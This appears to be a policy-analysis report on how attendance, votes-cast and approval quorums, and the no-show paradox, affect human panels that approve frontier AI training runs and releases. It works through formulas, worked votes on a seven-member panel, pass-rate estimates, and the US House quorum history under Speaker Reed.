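# Attendance quorums, approval quorums and the no-show paradox in joint approval of frontier AI training runs and releases

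## Joint approval of training runs and releases, and what can be counted

Joint approval means that a decision needs the agreement of more than one person or body. They have to settle in advance how to combine their votes, and the hard part is usually how to treat members who abstain or are absent. A common solution is a quorum, which makes a vote count only if enough members are present, enough vote, or enough vote in favour, depending on the rule. Some quorum rules cause what voting theorists call the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by staying away than by voting as they prefer. Most research on the paradox concerns parliaments and referendums, but the same rules matter when a much smaller group of overseers has to approve the training or release of an advanced AI model.

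### What the overseers approve

In a training run, a developer uses large numbers of chips to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model does well on its training material. Frontier runs produce the most advanced models of their day, and writers on AI policy define these models in two ways. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines them as the models trained with the most compute (calculation) so far, which may also pose risks to national security. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adopts the British government's definition, which is based on ability and covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

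A release makes the model available to people outside the company, though staff may use it before then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so the same model may come up for approval several times.

Approving releases is a more familiar idea than approving training runs, but a model can do harm while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 therefore requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, regardless of deployment plans. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

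An overseer is a person or body with a formal say in whether a run or release goes ahead. The team that knows a model best also answers for its schedule and budget, so it helps to have other overseers who do not. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring. It quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in court to "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models".

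Company policies do not always make clear how many overseers have to agree. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes a Google DeepMind provision that sends certain response plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for approval. The provision lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so approval might be needed from only one council or from all three.

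Governments have also become overseers, at least in effect. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. That month OpenAI said it would let the government review its models before release under a voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had not made public. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or what would happen if officials did not respond.

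Outside auditors may become the next overseers. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI on 29 September 2026. The labs have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor is an overseer in the sense above only if the developer needs the auditor's consent, not just a report. It then matters what happens when the auditor is late.

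### Yes, no, abstention and absence

Overseers vote on a proposal, normally to start or continue a training run or to release a model. Each overseer can vote yes, vote no, abstain, or be absent. *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) presents a general model of voting rules based on these four actions and uses it to classify the rules of European parliaments. Neither abstention nor absence adds to the yes or no votes, but a member who abstains is present, and some rules count the members present.

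If nobody may abstain or stay away, requiring more yes votes than no votes is the same as requiring yes votes from more than half the panel. On a panel of three, two or three yes votes meet both requirements, while one or none meets neither. The Norwegian parliament roughly fits this case, since members should be present for votes in the full chamber and all of them have to vote for or against.

A majority of votes cast and an absolute majority can give different results once members may abstain or stay away. A proposal has a majority of votes cast if more members vote yes than no, however many abstain or are absent. It has an absolute majority if more than half of all members, present or not, vote yes, which here means two of the three. If one member votes yes, another abstains and the third is ill, the proposal has a majority of votes cast but not an absolute majority. Each member can vote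 yes, vote no, abstain or be absent, so there are 64 possible combinations for three members. The two tests disagree in 12 of them, all cases where one member votes yes and the other two abstain or are absent.

The Swedish Riksdag decides by a majority of votes cast, while the Spanish Congress needs a majority of all its members to pass organic laws. Finland's rule is in between, requiring yes votes from more than half of the members present. An abstention there has the same effect as a no vote, but an absence does not, so whether a member abstains or leaves the room can decide a vote even where there is no quorum requirement.

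It is not obvious which test suits a safety panel. When approval requires a majority of votes cast, a member can abstain without helping either side. Laruelle and Valenciano point out that this is impossible under an absolute majority, because every member who does not vote yes makes the proposal harder to pass. An overseer who withdraws over a conflict of interest therefore counts against the release, despite meaning to be neutral.

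### Three kinds of quorum

If a proposal needs only a majority of votes cast, one yes vote carries it when everybody else abstains or stays at home. Quorums are the usual remedy for this weakness, and they differ in what they count.

The worked examples from here on use a panel of seven overseers. All seven seats are filled, each member has one vote, and nobody has a casting vote or a veto. The panel decides by a majority of votes cast and may also require a quorum. A tie defeats the proposal.

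An **attendance quorum** is the minimum number of members who must be present for a decision to be valid. Suppose the panel sets it at four. If four members come, one votes yes and three abstain, the proposal passes by one vote to none. If one of the abstainers had stayed away, the vote would have been invalid because only three members would have been present. The quorum therefore doesn't ensure that more than one member supports the proposal. Attendance quorums are the most common kind in parliaments. The quorum is 40 of 650 members in the British House of Commons, and half the members in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives and the Italian Chamber of Deputies. In a referendum, it is the percentage of registered voters who must take part for the vote to be valid. Writers on referendums call this a participation quorum. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional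 matters, calls it a quorum of participation in *Referendums in Europe*.

A **votes-cast quorum** is a minimum total of yes and no votes, so abstentions do not count towards it. If the panel sets this quorum at four, the meeting with one yes and three abstentions falls short because only one vote was cast. A meeting of all seven members also falls short if three vote yes and four abstain. The US Congress had a quorum of this kind until 1890, when Speaker Thomas Reed replaced it with an attendance quorum.

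An **approval quorum** is a minimum number of yes votes, required in addition to a majority of votes cast. If the seven-member panel sets it at three, a proposal with two yes votes and five abstentions fails, even though every member attended. A proposal with three votes in favour and two against passes. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010) gave the example of referendums in Germany, where more than a quarter of the electorate had to vote yes. For citizens' initiatives, several American states have a participation quorum and Wyoming has an approval quorum, according to *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*.

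On a seven-member panel, an approval quorum of four is the same as requiring an absolute majority, because the other three members can never outvote four yes votes. An approval quorum is a distinct rule only if it is set lower, for example at three.

Engineers and lawyers may use the word "quorum" differently. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, proposes a format for proving that enough people have approved a risky action by an AI agent. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working text that does not have the standing of an internet standard. Its "quorum" is a number of approvals from distinct people. A company secretary would more likely take the word to mean the number of directors at the meeting. A policy that says only "a quorum of four" could mean either, and the two readings can give opposite results. If four members attend,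 one votes yes and three abstain, the attendance quorum is met but the approval quorum is three approvals short.

### Two meanings of blocking by default

Designers of approval rules may say that the panel should "block by default" when overseers are missing, which seems prudent for a dangerous technology. There are two ways to arrange that.

The rule may be to **block without a quorum**, so that if too few members attend, the vote is invalid and the run or release does not go ahead. Participation quorums ordinarily work this way in referendums. *Approval Quorums Dominate Participation Quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2010) defines a participation quorum as a turnout threshold below which the status quo stays in place. On the panel of seven, with an attendance quorum of four, a release with three yes votes and four absences is blocked because only three members are present.

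The default may instead apply to each member, a rule called **absence counted as refusal**. Only a yes vote helps the proposal, so an absence has the effect of a no, however many other members attend. Three yes votes and four absences again stop the release, this time because the four absences count as refusals and outnumber the yes votes.

The outcome is the same, which is probably why people so often confuse the two defaults. But the outcomes differ if three members vote yes, two vote no and two are absent. Under block without a quorum, the proposal passes by three votes to two, because five members are present, one more than the attendance quorum requires. If absence counts as refusal, the two absent members are added to the two who voted no, and the proposal fails by three to four. Block without a quorum has no effect once enough members are present, and those still missing are not counted,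 whereas absence counted as refusal applies to each missing member at every meeting. Whether blocking by default cures the no-show paradox depends on this difference.

When a training run is already in progress, "the status quo" could mean that the run continues, so the effect of a quorum rule depends on how the motion is worded. If motions fail without a quorum, a missed quorum stops the run only if the overseers have to vote to continue it. If they have to vote to pause it instead, the run continues.

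Côrte-Real and Pereira (2002), who studied rules for referendums on a single yes-or-no question, recommend that designers first consciously choose how to interpret abstention and then derive the rule from that interpretation. In their setting, abstention includes staying at home. A panel of overseers can distinguish abstention from absence. It may decide that a member who abstains after hearing the evidence has conveyed something different from one who never looked at it, or it may decide to treat them alike. Even if the panel doesn't decide, whatever rule it uses to count votes will give abstention and absence some effect.

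Laruelle and Valenciano prove that, under all the rules in their model, an overseer who favours a proposal can never do better than to vote yes. An opponent, however, may do better by voting no or by staying away, depending on the rule and on what the others do. For each way of counting, we therefore need to work out which proposals pass and who gains by staying away.

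## Which proposals pass under each counting rule

A rule that requires "a majority" is incomplete unless it specifies a majority of what. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, gives the example of the US Senate's vote on the Twelfth Amendment, which needed two thirds. Of the 34 senators, 22 voted for the amendment, ten voted against, and the other two have no recorded vote. Twenty-two was enough for two thirds of the 32 votes cast, but one too few for two thirds of the whole Senate. The amendment became part of the Constitution, so the count based on votes cast evidently prevailed.

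One US federal appeals court had ten judges, which makes it closer in size to a panel of overseers. Its rule for rehearing a case before the full court required a majority of all ten judges, including those unavailable. Five of the eight available judges voted to rehear a case, but six votes were needed, so the full court did not rehear it.

Formulas avoid this ambiguity. Let Y be the number of members who vote yes, N the number who vote no, A the number who abstain and H the number who are absent (for "home"). On the panel of seven, Y + N + A + H = 7.

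### Four kinds of majority

Laruelle and Valenciano define four majorities, each of which requires yes votes from more than half of some group. The group always includes the members who vote yes or no, and it may also include the abstainers, the absentees or both. For example, a majority of members present requires Y to be more than half of Y + N + A, which simplifies to Y > N + A. The other formulas simplify in the same way.

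| Majority | Formula | Who has the same effect as a no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Y > N | Nobody else |
| Majority of members present | Y > N + A | Abstainers |
| Majority of non-abstaining members | Y > N + H | Absentees |
| Absolute majority | Y > N + A + H | Abstainers and absentees |

A proposal with an absolute majority also has the other three majorities, because yes votes that outnumber N + A + H also outnumber any part of that sum. Any of these majorities implies a majority of votes cast, because each requires more yes votes than N. But a proposal can have a majority of members present without a majority of non-abstaining members, and vice versa. With three yes votes and four absences, it has a majority of members present but not of non-abstaining members. If the four absentees attend and abstain, it has a majority of non-abstaining members but not of members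 present.

An Alabama judge whom Vermeule quotes found that a clause in the state's constitution could refer to any of three of the four majorities. The clause requires "a majority of each house" to vote for a bill. Suppose 53 of the 105 representatives are present, the minimum for a quorum. A bill needs 53 yes votes if the clause refers to all members, and 27 if it refers to those present. If it refers only to those who vote, a bill can pass by ten votes to five.

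Whether the required share is taken from votes cast or from all members can matter more than the size of the share. In Vermeule's example of a 100-member body, 51 members attend and all of them vote. A majority of votes cast is 26, two thirds of votes cast is 34, and an absolute majority of all members is 51. At that attendance, requiring an absolute majority would make a panel's approval much harder to win than requiring two thirds of votes cast.

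The rule requiring a majority of non-abstaining members is little known, and Laruelle and Valenciano had not found a parliament that used it. It may suit overseers better than legislators because, unlike an absolute majority, it lets a member with a conflict of interest abstain without affecting either side, while absence still counts as refusal.

It also guarantees a minimum attendance without a separate quorum. If Y is greater than N + H, then so is Y + A. Since N + H counts everyone else on the panel, the members who vote yes or abstain must be more than half of it, so at least four of the seven must attend for a proposal to pass. But a proposal can pass with one yes vote and six abstentions, so a panel that adopted this majority might still want a minimum number of yes votes.

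Policies that refer to "members not abstaining" need careful wording, because the phrase has another meaning. Flater (2024), in *Measuring social consensus*, lists four groups from which a voting body can calculate a majority: all seats, filled seats, members present, and members who did not abstain. The last group contains only those who voted yes or no, whereas Laruelle and Valenciano's non-abstaining members include absentees. The difference between all seats and filled seats matters when there are vacancies. If two of the seven seats are empty, an absolute majority is four votes when calculated from all seats but three when calculated from filled seats.

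### Adding a quorum

In the formulas below, q is the quorum's threshold and the panel has seven members. The weak approval quorum counts abstainers together with supporters, and the rejection quorum limits the number of no votes.

| Quorum | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attendance quorum | Y + N + A ≥ q |
| Votes-cast quorum | Y + N ≥ q |
| Approval quorum | Y ≥ q |
| Weak approval quorum | Y + A ≥ q |
| Rejection quorum | Y + A + H ≥ q, or equivalently N ≤ 7 − q |

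The "at least q" form follows Pauly's *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness* (2013), which uses it to prove a theorem about which rules make sincere voting safe. Pauly's "participation quorum" counts only yes and no votes, so it is a votes-cast quorum in the terms used here. Laruelle and Valenciano instead require more than a given fraction of the members. On a panel of seven, more than half means at least four. On a panel of eight, "at least half" means at least four and "more than half" means at least five, so a drafter who treats the phrases as equivalent changes the rule.

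At the same threshold, the approval quorum is stricter than the votes-cast quorum, which is stricter than the attendance quorum. The proof is just arithmetic. The number of yes votes cannot exceed the number of yes and no votes together, and that number cannot exceed the number of members present:

Y ≤ Y + N ≤ Y + N + A

If Y is at least four, the other two sums are too. With the same majority requirement, every proposal that passes with an approval quorum of four therefore passes with a votes-cast quorum of four, and every proposal that passes with a votes-cast quorum of four passes with an attendance quorum of four.

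Laruelle and Valenciano prove a similar result with the weak approval quorum in the middle. They leave out the votes-cast quorum because it violates one of their conditions for a sensible voting rule, that a passing proposal should never fail because an opponent abstains instead of voting no. Suppose the quorum is four votes cast, and a proposal gets three yes votes and one no vote. It passes, but if the opponent abstains, only three votes are cast and it fails. It is odd for a rule to make abstention more damaging than a no vote, but the US Congress used such a rule for a long time, and a policy that requires "at least four votes" could easily introduce one.

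The rejection quorum cannot be placed in this order. With a threshold of five, it allows at most two no votes, so a proposal with four yes votes and three no votes would fail, although it would pass under an attendance quorum of five. Three yes votes and four absences would meet the rejection quorum but not the attendance quorum. A rejection quorum of four has no effect on this panel when a majority of votes cast is also necessary, because a proposal with four no votes would lose anyway. A threshold of seven gives every member a veto, since a single no vote defeats the proposal.

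Some parliaments combine several conditions. According to Laruelle and Valenciano, an ordinary motion in the Turkish parliament needed more than a third of all members to attend, and yes votes from a majority of those present and more than a quarter of all members. A panel of overseers can also set separate minimums for attendance and yes votes. With the same fractions, a panel of seven would need at least three members present and at least two yes votes.

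All these formulas divide results into those that pass and those that do not. Flater also distinguishes a proposal that gets too little support from a vote that misses its quorum. He calls the latter a "null result" because it gives too little evidence of what the members think. The consequences can differ too. When a local referendum in the Netherlands misses its quorum, Pauly notes, the city council votes on the matter itself. If an overseers' policy blocks a proposal when the vote misses its quorum, it should therefore say whether the developer can resubmit the proposal or whether somebody else then decides.

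### Six votes on a panel of seven

The table applies the rules to six possible votes, with counts in the order yes, no, abstain, absent. The proposal needs a majority of votes cast under every rule except those requiring a majority of members present or a majority of non-abstaining members. The approval quorum of four is the same as an absolute majority on this panel, so one column covers both.

| Votes | No quorum | Majority of members present | Majority of non-abstaining members | Attendance quorum of 4 | Votes-cast quorum of 4 | Approval quorum of 4 | Approval quorum of 3 |
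|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0,0,4) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| (3,1,0,3) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| (2,1,1,3) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| (4,0,0,3) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| (3,2,2,0) | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| (4,3,0,0) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

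All six proposals have more yes votes than no votes, so they pass when there is no quorum. Only the two with four yes votes pass under every rule in the table, and one of those has three no votes. The approval quorum does not measure the strength of the opposition, so it treats a vote of four to three the same as a vote of four to none.

The vote (2,1,1,3) meets the attendance quorum but not the votes-cast quorum, because one of the four members present abstains. With three yes votes, two no votes and two abstentions, the whole panel has heard the case and more members support the proposal than oppose it. But it fails under an approval quorum of four, and it also lacks a majority of members present. Whether that is a fault depends on why the two members abstained. If they were not convinced the release is safe, the panel may well want it to fail.

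The first two rows differ only in one member, who is absent in the first and votes no in the second. Yet under both the attendance and votes-cast quorums, the first proposal fails and the second passes.

These six examples could be unrepresentative of the 120 ways seven members can divide among the four actions, counting only how many members take each action. A proposal passes in 50 of the 120 with no quorum, 43 with an attendance quorum of four, 27 with a votes-cast quorum of four and 20 with an approval quorum of four. These counts show how much the quorums differ at the same threshold, but they are not pass rates, because the 120 results are not equally likely.

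An approval quorum of three passes 32 of the 120, five more than the votes-cast quorum of four, even though approval quorums are stricter at equal thresholds. When at least four members vote and the yes side wins, at least three of them have voted yes, so the approval quorum of three passes everything that the votes-cast quorum of four passes. The five extra proposals have three yes votes and none against, with the other four members abstaining or absent.

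### How often proposals pass

To estimate pass rates, we need to assume how likely each action is. Suppose each of the seven members attends with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and everyone who attends votes, with a probability of 0.7 of voting yes. Each member then has a 56% chance of voting yes, a 24% chance of voting no and a 20% chance of being absent. The probability of any particular combination of Y, N and H is

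7! / (Y! × N! × H!) × 0.56^Y × 0.24^N × 0.20^H

where 7! means 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that pass gives the pass rate. The pass rates here and below are this report's own calculations.

With no quorum, about 79% of proposals pass. An attendance quorum of four lowers this to 76%, as does a votes-cast quorum of four, because the two are identical when nobody abstains. An approval quorum of three lowers it to 77%, and an approval quorum of four lowers it to 63%.

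An attendance quorum of four has little effect because at least four members attend 97% of the time. On average 5.6 members attend but only 3.9 vote yes, so an approval quorum of four is much harder to meet. An attendance quorum would have to be between five and six to be roughly as strict. The pass rate is 69% with an attendance quorum of five and 46% with a quorum of six.

The same threshold is therefore not equally strict under both rules, and a panel can switch rules with little effect on how often it approves proposals. Moving from an attendance quorum of four to an approval quorum of three raises the pass rate by only about one percentage point. It does change which proposals pass, because only the approval quorum blocks a release with just one or two yes votes. A developer that objects to an approval quorum because it would delay too many releases may be objecting to a threshold of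 four rather than to approval quorums in general.

The higher approval quorum lowers the pass rate mostly because members are absent. When members attend with probability 0.8, the pass rate is 13 percentage points lower with an approval quorum of four than with an attendance quorum of four. When they attend with probability 0.95, the rates are 82% and 84% respectively. When everybody attends and votes, 87% of proposals pass under either rule.

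Even without a quorum, a single absence matters, because the six remaining members can tie. If a tie preserves the status quo, the panel passes 74% of proposals with one member absent, compared with 84% with two absent.

A rule that passes fewer proposals is not necessarily safer or better. Dougherty and Edward (2010), in *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule*, compared a majority of votes cast with an absolute majority on five criteria, including how much members could expect to gain from decisions. When members voted sincerely, the majority of votes cast did better on four of the five criteria under most conditions, with or without a quorum. The two rules performed much more similarly when members voted strategically. Safety panels may have reason to weigh mistakes differently, since a delayed release is easier to correct than a dangerous one.

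### When overseers read the same evidence

Votes on medical devices provide a partial check on these assumptions. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) examined 49 meetings at which outside experts advised the US Food and Drug Administration on whether to approve a device. Of the votes cast, 69.3% were in favour, 23.6% were against and 7.1% were abstentions. A yes probability of 0.7 is therefore reasonable for an expert panel, but assuming that nobody abstains is unrealistic. The data do not help with attendance, because the only uncast votes, five of 526 eligible, seem to belong to people who came to the meeting and then missed the vote.

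The assumption that members vote independently is harder to defend. A majority favoured approval in 43 of the 49 meetings, or 88%. If the members of an eleven-person panel, about the average size, voted independently at the rates above, a majority would favour approval 94% of the time. We would then expect about three of the 49 meetings to have no majority in favour, and there were six. With so few meetings the difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if weak applications put off several members at once.

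*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains why this happens. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer should conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. Even if the jurors never influence each other, their votes are independent only given the evidence. Across many trials, the vote totals come from a mixture of two distributions, one for evidence that points towards guilt and one for evidence that points towards innocence.

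Overseers who all read the same safety report are in much the same position. The last column of the table gives the results if the evidence favours approval for three proposals out of four and each overseer who attends has a 90% chance of voting the way the evidence points. The average probability of a yes vote is still 0.7 (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and attendance is still 0.8. In the middle column, votes are still independent but are divided among yes, no and abstention, as in the device panels.

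| Rule | Independent votes, no abstentions | Independent votes, 7.1% abstaining | Shared evidence, no abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| Attendance quorum of 4 | 76% | 81% | 71% |
| Votes-cast quorum of 4 | 76% | 78% | 71% |
| Approval quorum of 3 | 77% | 80% | 73% |
| Approval quorum of 4 | 63% | 62% | 67% |

The approval quorum of four is necessarily still the strictest rule, but with shared evidence its pass rate is only about four percentage points below the attendance quorum's, instead of 13, because close votes are rarer when members tend to agree. The approval quorum of three is slightly more permissive than the attendance quorum of four when nobody abstains, but slightly stricter when 7.1% do. The exact figures are not a good basis for choosing between rules, particularly when they differ by only a point or two.

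In the shared-evidence model, when the evidence is against approval, fewer than one proposal in 200 passes under any of these rules, even with no quorum. When the evidence favours approval, 95% of proposals pass with an attendance quorum of four and 90% with an approval quorum of four. In this example, the approval quorum mainly holds up proposals that the panel would have approved if more members had come. It would stop more bad proposals if overseers were less competent or under pressure to approve.

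A quorum cannot correct for misleading evidence that all the voters share. In Dietrich and List's model, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence correctly, but it does not improve the evidence. Suppose an AI model is as likely to be safe as unsafe before the review, and the evidence points the wrong way one time in ten in either case. Even a unanimous yes from a very large panel would leave a 10% chance that the AI model was unsafe. Four yes votes based on one developer's test results are weaker support than four based on separate tests, but an approval quorum counts them the same.

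When members' opinions are correlated, the votes of those present are evidence about the views of those absent. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) derives a quorum from this idea instead of assuming one. In its model, every level of overall support is equally likely at the start, and a planner decides after each batch of votes whether to stop or wait. The lead needed to stop depends on how many people have voted and how much time remains. Under the same starting assumption, if only three members of a seven-member panel vote and all three vote yes, there is a 69 in 70 chance that a majority of the whole panel is in favour, but an attendance quorum of four would still block the proposal.

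That inference depends on the absentees being similar to those who voted, which is doubtful if some members are absent because of their views. Several members can also be absent at once for ordinary reasons, such as a holiday or an emergency at the company. Suppose each member attends with probability 0.9 at three meetings out of four and 0.5 at the rest. Average attendance is still 0.8, but the panel falls short of an attendance quorum of four at about 13% of meetings, compared with 3% when absences are independent.

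## How a vote against can carry a proposal

Suppose the panel of seven has an attendance quorum of four, and only three overseers come to a meeting about a release. All three favour it, but the vote is invalid and the release does not go ahead. Now suppose a fourth overseer, who thinks the model is unsafe, arrives and votes no. The quorum is now met, so the release passes by three votes to one.

By attending, the opponent added one no vote and one member present. The no vote cut the lead from three to two, which still left a majority, and the extra member completed the quorum. If the opponent had stayed away, the release would have failed.

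The name "no-show paradox" comes from a 1983 article by Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams about elections in which voters rank several candidates. Suppose 19 people rank three candidates, and the one with the fewest first choices drops out. Anna has five first choices, Ben six and Carla eight, so Anna drops out. Her supporters all rank Ben second, and he beats Carla by 11 to 8. If two more people vote with the same ranking as Anna's supporters, Anna has seven first choices and Ben drops out instead. If four of his six supporters prefer Carla to Anna, Carla wins by 12 to 9, even though the two extra voters ranked her last. Hervé Moulin later proved that such cases are unavoidable in a large family of ranking methods.

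A yes-or-no vote has no third candidate, and under a plain majority an extra no vote can never help the yes side. In *The voter who wasn't there* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004), Côrte-Real and Pereira found that quorums bring the no-show paradox back. Designers add quorums to make results representative, but the paper's main theorem is that no rule can guarantee representative results when people may abstain, unless the designer assumes something about what the abstainers want. An attendance quorum of four rests on no consistent assumption about them, because four absences stop a release, as if the absent members opposed it, while three have no effect.

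### When one more no vote is enough

Let Y, N and A count the yes votes, no votes and abstentions of the members present before the opponent arrives, and let q be the attendance quorum. The opponent's no vote carries the proposal exactly when

Y + N + A = q − 1 and Y − N ≥ 2

A vote against can carry a proposal only if the other voters are one short of the quorum and their yes votes (Y) outnumber their no votes (N) by at least two. For the proposal to pass after the opponent has voted, Y must be greater than N + 1, which requires that lead. The proposal therefore already had a majority without the opponent, so it can only have failed for lack of a quorum. The opponent's arrival completed the quorum, so the panel was exactly one member short.

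With a quorum of four and three members present, two situations meet the condition. All three may vote yes, as in the opening example, or two may vote yes while the third abstains. In the second case, the release passes by two votes to one once the opponent arrives and votes no. If the three split two to one in favour, the opponent's vote produces a tie, so the release fails whether or not the opponent attends.

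The paradox cannot occur with a quorum below three, because yes votes must lead by two before the opponent arrives, which takes at least two members. A three-member panel with a quorum of two therefore avoids it. If the same panel requires all three members to attend, two supporters cannot pass a proposal unless the opponent also attends, in which case it passes by two votes to one.

Requiring a majority of members present does not solve the problem. Yes votes must then exceed no votes and abstentions combined by at least two, which rules out the case with two yes votes and an abstention. But the opening example is unchanged, because its three yes votes exceed the opponent's single no by two. Laruelle and Valenciano found this combination of majority and quorum in the German Bundestag, the Italian Senate and several other parliaments. Requiring a larger majority, such as two-thirds, does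 not help either, because three votes to one is 75%.

A minimum number of yes votes also doesn't prevent this problem if the attendance quorum is higher than that minimum. The Turkish parliament's thresholds, scaled down to seven members, require three members present and two yes votes. If only two supporters attend, the proposal fails for lack of a quorum. If an opponent also attends and votes no, the proposal passes by two to one.

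Supporters have no such reason to stay away as long as a missed quorum and a defeat have the same consequences. Pauly shows that they can have one when the consequences differ, as in the Dutch local referendums where a missed quorum returns the matter to the city council. Suppose three overseers who oppose a release are present and one supporter is deciding whether to attend. If the supporter attends, the panel validly rejects the release by three to one. If the supporter stays away, the quorum is missed, no decision is made, and the developer may be able to try again the following week. A policy that treats a missed quorum more leniently than a rejection therefore sometimes gives both sides a reason to stay away.

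### Whether the opponent should stay away

If nobody abstains, an opponent who can see how many others are in the room or on the call can work out whether to join them. With three others present, the opponent should stay out, because the vote will then fall short of the quorum and be invalid. With five others present, the opponent should join and vote no, which turns a vote of three to two into a tie. With any other number, the choice makes no difference to the result. Two or fewer others cannot reach the quorum even if the opponent joins. Four or six others meet the quorum on their own, and a majority among an even number of voters leads by at least two votes, so one more no vote cannot overturn it.

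It is harder to decide in advance. Suppose each of the other six attends independently with probability p, and everyone who attends votes yes with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3. Staying away blocks a release that a no vote would have let through only if exactly three others come and all vote yes. The probability of that is

20 × (0.7p)³ × (1 − p)³

where 20 is the number of ways to choose three members from six. Voting no blocks a release that absence would have let through only if exactly five others come and vote three to two in favour, which has probability

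6 × p⁵ × (1 − p) × 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²

The probabilities in this section are this report's own calculations. At 80% attendance, staying away helps the opponent in about 2.8% of cases, voting no helps in about 12.1%, and the choice makes no difference in the other 85%. At 50% attendance, staying away helps in 10.7% of cases and voting no helps in 2.9%, so staying away is much better for the opponent. At that level, the release would pass 24% of the time if the opponent stayed away and 32% of the time if the opponent came and voted against it. The two options are equally good when attendance is about 66%.

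An opponent on a well-attended panel therefore seems to have little reason to stay away, provided the others vote independently. But in the earlier model in which overseers share the same evidence, with attendance still at 80%, staying away helps in 4.5% of cases and voting no helps in only 2.2%, because a single no vote seldom decides the outcome when the others tend to agree.

The level of the quorum matters even more. The table returns to independent votes, with attendance of 80%.

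| Attendance quorum | Staying away helps | Voting no helps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| 6 | 20.8% | 0% |
| 7 | 19.5% | 0% |

A panel might raise its quorum from four to five or six so that more members examine a dangerous model, but this makes staying away the opponent's better option. At six, a lone opponent can never gain by voting no, because any vote that is valid without them has six voters and a lead of at least two.

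### Blocking from inside the room

Under a votes-cast quorum, an opponent can attend the meeting and still block the release by abstaining. The condition is the same as before except that abstainers do not count, so without the opponent's vote, Y + N must be one short of the quorum and yes must lead by at least two. In Pauly's example, the quorum is three and there are five voters, of whom two favour a change, one opposes it and two abstain. The opponent can keep the status quo only by abstaining too.

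The US House of Representatives worked this way for much of the nineteenth century. Members who opposed a bill stayed in their seats but did not answer when the clerk called their names. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 4*, a collection of House rulings, traces the tactic to at least 1834. Speakers of both parties held that only the roll call could show whether enough members had taken part.

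On 29 January 1890 the House voted on whether to take up a disputed election in West Virginia. There were 161 yes votes and one or two no votes (the record gives both figures), a few short of a quorum, and 166 members did not vote. If four of those members had voted no, they would have completed the quorum and the motion would have passed overwhelmingly. Speaker Thomas Reed told the clerk to record 41 of them by name as present and refusing to vote, and ruled that they counted towards the quorum. When James McCreary of Kentucky protested, according to American Heritage's *1890 one hundred years ago*, Reed answered that he was merely stating that "the gentleman from Kentucky is present. Does he deny it?"

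The Democrats appealed against the ruling. The next day the House set the appeal aside by 162 votes to none. The opponents again stayed silent, and Reed again counted enough of them to make a quorum.

Reed argued that the House's constitutional power to compel absent members to attend would be useless if those members, once brought in, could become absent again by keeping quiet. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the resulting rule in *United States v. Ballin* (1892), a case about import duties on worsted cloth. The House had passed the law 138 to 0, counting 74 silent members toward the quorum. The court held that a quorum depends on the "mere presence of a majority" and not on what those members choose to do.

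There was a serious argument for the older practice. In 1875 Speaker James Blaine refused to count silent members, although he did not doubt that a quorum was in the hall. He said that some state legislatures had committed great frauds by declaring a quorum present when the roll call showed otherwise. The danger was real, and even Reed's lists needed correcting. In February 1891 a member objected that William Oates, whom the clerk had noted as present, had not been in the hall. The House was able to remove Oates because the list gave names. An overseers' policy that lets the chair certify attendance should likewise require a list of names, particularly if the developer appoints the chair.

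The next Congress went back to counting only voting members toward the quorum, and the Congress after that could not get its business done. In April 1894 it voted 213 to 47 to count members present again, as Reed notes in his manual of procedure, which the Washington State Legislature publishes. The manual describes the principle as "a present quorum and not a voting quorum".

Reed's ruling stopped members from blocking House business by staying silent, but they could still try to block it by leaving. Under the rules that the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints in the House manual, as few as 15 members can order the others to attend. If a panel of overseers copies the quorum but not this power, its members can still block decisions by leaving.

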